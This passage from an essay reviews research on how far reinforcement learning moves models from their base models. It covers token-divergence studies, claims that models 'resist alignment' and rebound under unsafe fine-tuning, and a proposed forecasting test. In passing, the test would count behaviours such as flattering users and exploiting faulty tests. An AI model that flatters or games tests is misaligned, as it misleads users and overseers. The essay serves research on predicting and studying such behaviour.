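Researchers also disagree about how much a given amount of reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities. The essay *How well does RL scale* argues that it scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of the gains come from letting models reason for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If efficiency is changing that fast, devoting the same share of compute to reinforcement learning could have quite different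 effects on models trained a year apart.

### Distance from the base model

A more direct approach is to compare the probabilities that a base model and its finished version give to the same text. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time.

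The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The tokens that carried an answer's facts were usually the base model's first choice too. Lin and colleagues also found that, on their own test, base models could match or beat some finished models when the prompt included instructions and three well-written sample answers. They concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches a style.

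These models are now old, and the method makes a base model look more similar to the chat model than it would if it wrote the answer by itself. This is because the base model is given the chat model's words up to each point, including an opening such as "Thank you for asking!" that it might never have written. Disagreements on the top choice for the next token are more common near the beginning, but even if they were spread evenly, a base model writing alone would depart from the chat model's answer after four or five tokens. One early "sorry" can also turn an answer into a refusal, although it counts as only one token.

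In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two versions were trained with different recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. DAPO has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. They had each trained version solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and measured how far its probabilities were from the base model's at each position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

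The divergence between the trained model and its base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. Even where the divergence was large, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. About 5% of DAPO's first choices at those positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a base model can already do.

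But the few changed tokens accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers let one model write a solution and replaced its token with the other model's choice only where the two models diverged. The table shows the average number of replacements needed to bring one model to about the same accuracy as the other.

| Model writing the solution | Source of the replacements | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
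|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Many of the replacements would seem interchangeable to a human reader, but they led to different lines of reasoning. A forecaster could therefore predict nearly every token of a solution and still be wrong about whether it reaches the right answer. Token-by-token similarity to the base model is weak evidence that the pretraining text predicts what the finished model will achieve.

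The two studies don't form a trend, because they used different models, tasks and measures. But Meng and colleagues found that the divergence grew throughout one DAPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly at a small share of positions. The experiments didn't cover the much longer runs developers now use, or behavior such as flattery or cheating.

### Do models spring back?

Pretraining might still predict behaviour well if its effects outlast those of later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that they do. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into two parts. Resistance is a model's tendency to keep its pretrained distribution. Rebound is its tendency to return to that distribution under further training, and to return faster the more thoroughly developers have trained it away.

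Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability q can be stored in about −log₂ q bits, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. They consider a model with limited capacity that compresses three datasets at once: a large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment and a very small one that disturbs the result. They derive that, as the disturbance grows, compression of the alignment data changes faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor of about the ratio of their sizes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

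The same ratio appears in a simplified case with 10,000 pretraining examples, half of them safe, and 100 alignment examples, all safe. A model that fits a single probability to all of them will respond safely 5,100 times in 10,100, or 50.5% of the time. Adding ten unsafe examples lowers this to 5,100 in 10,110. The average loss on the alignment examples rises by 0.00099 nats, while the loss on the pretraining examples changes by about 0.000009, roughly a hundredth as much.

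The example also shows that the argument understates the effect of post-training. Even before the disturbance, this model is barely safer than one trained without any alignment examples, because those examples make up only 1% of its data. Real post-training changes behaviour far more than its share of the data would suggest, partly because it comes last. The theorem describes a model fitted to all the data together and leaves out the order of training, which made a large difference in Tice and colleagues' experiments with stories about AI. Ji and colleagues say the theorem's main theoretical limitation is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data.

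In one test of resistance, researchers saved three snapshots of Llama models during supervised fine-tuning and trained snapshots on one another's responses. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's responses always gave a lower loss than the reverse, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This could mean that returning to an earlier state is easier than moving away from it. The loss could also be lower because earlier snapshots write more predictable responses, or because later ones have had more training.

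To test rebound, researchers fine-tuned two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started out better but got worse faster before levelling off. In other experiments, the early decline was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

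The levelling off is consistent with a return to pretrained behaviour, but unsafe examples also teach a model to be unsafe. Further training on harmless examples is a cleaner test, and the revised results from Tice and colleagues showed no general drift back to pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and did not follow a model through all of its training, so their results don't show whether a model would revert after extensive reinforcement learning.

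*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still attributes pretraining's strong influence to its use of far more data than post-training. If volume is the cause, that influence should weaken as post-training grows. How much is unclear, because a reinforcement learning run has no fixed set of documents to compare in size with the pretraining corpus.

### What the persona authors expect

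Marks and colleagues expect larger post-training to make finished models less similar to their base models, and to give them more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona. They think this may weaken one of their reasons for trusting the persona view, which is that post-training adds little that is new. They describe the evidence that it adds little as mixed. One 2025 study found that models struggle to learn ciphers that are uncommon in pretraining data, while another found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch.

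Their other reason was that reusing a persona is an easy way for a model to fit its post-training. They are less sure that this one will still hold. It might fail if developers train models for work that no character in the text could do, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. But the growing amount of writing about earlier assistants could keep personas useful to later models.

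Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but the authors write that they had "not intuitively found" the persona view a weaker predictor that year. They work closely with the models and present this as an impression, without listing their predictions or counting how many were right. People who hold a theory also tend to remember the cases that fit it. The authors think the view could plausibly stay as useful as it has been or become much less useful.

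### A test over time

To test this properly, researchers would need to write down forecasts before training and score them on the same model as reinforcement learning increases. They could start from an open base model with a public corpus and save checkpoints when reinforcement learning had used, say, 1%, 10% and 100% as much computing as pretraining. Beforehand, they would commit to a list of behaviours they can count, such as how often the model flatters a user, admits ignorance or exploits a faulty test.

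One group of forecasters would see only the corpus, another only the tasks and the scoring rules, and a third could also sample from the base model. Each would predict the rate of every behaviour at every checkpoint. A simple baseline would predict that the new model behaves like the developer's previous one. If E is the average squared gap between predicted and observed rates, a group's skill is

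1 − E(forecast)/E(baseline).

Suppose the model flatters users in 50% of conversations, the corpus group predicted 40%, and the previous model's rate was 30%. The squared error is 0.01 for the group's prediction and 0.04 for the previous model's rate, so the group's skill on this item is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. A skill of zero would mean that reading the corpus led to a prediction no more accurate than the previous model's rate.

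If the corpus group's skill fell from checkpoint to checkpoint while the skill of the group with the scoring rules held steady or rose, the text would be losing its value as a predictor. If both groups' skill fell, the model might just be getting harder to predict. Researchers would also need a comparison model that received the same amount of extra training on text, to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of more training in general. They would need to repeat each run, since Golechha and colleagues got very different misconduct rates from two runs of the same model.

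Existing studies cover parts of this design. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of one model, but they varied the amount of pretraining and measured mostly mathematics. They found a link between a base model's pass@k and its results after reinforcement learning, but they found it in finished runs and did not predict the results in advance. On six general benchmarks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning left scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning on a narrow subject can leave a model's other abilities largely unchanged, at least in a model with 1 billion parameters.

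Meng and colleagues followed a model through reinforcement learning, but they measured its distance from the base model and made no forecasts. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tracked behaviour during the same kind of training and also made no forecasts from the corpus. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues came closest to a quantitative prediction by estimating how many longer runs would learn a rare behaviour, but only for a tiny model in a puzzle world they designed.
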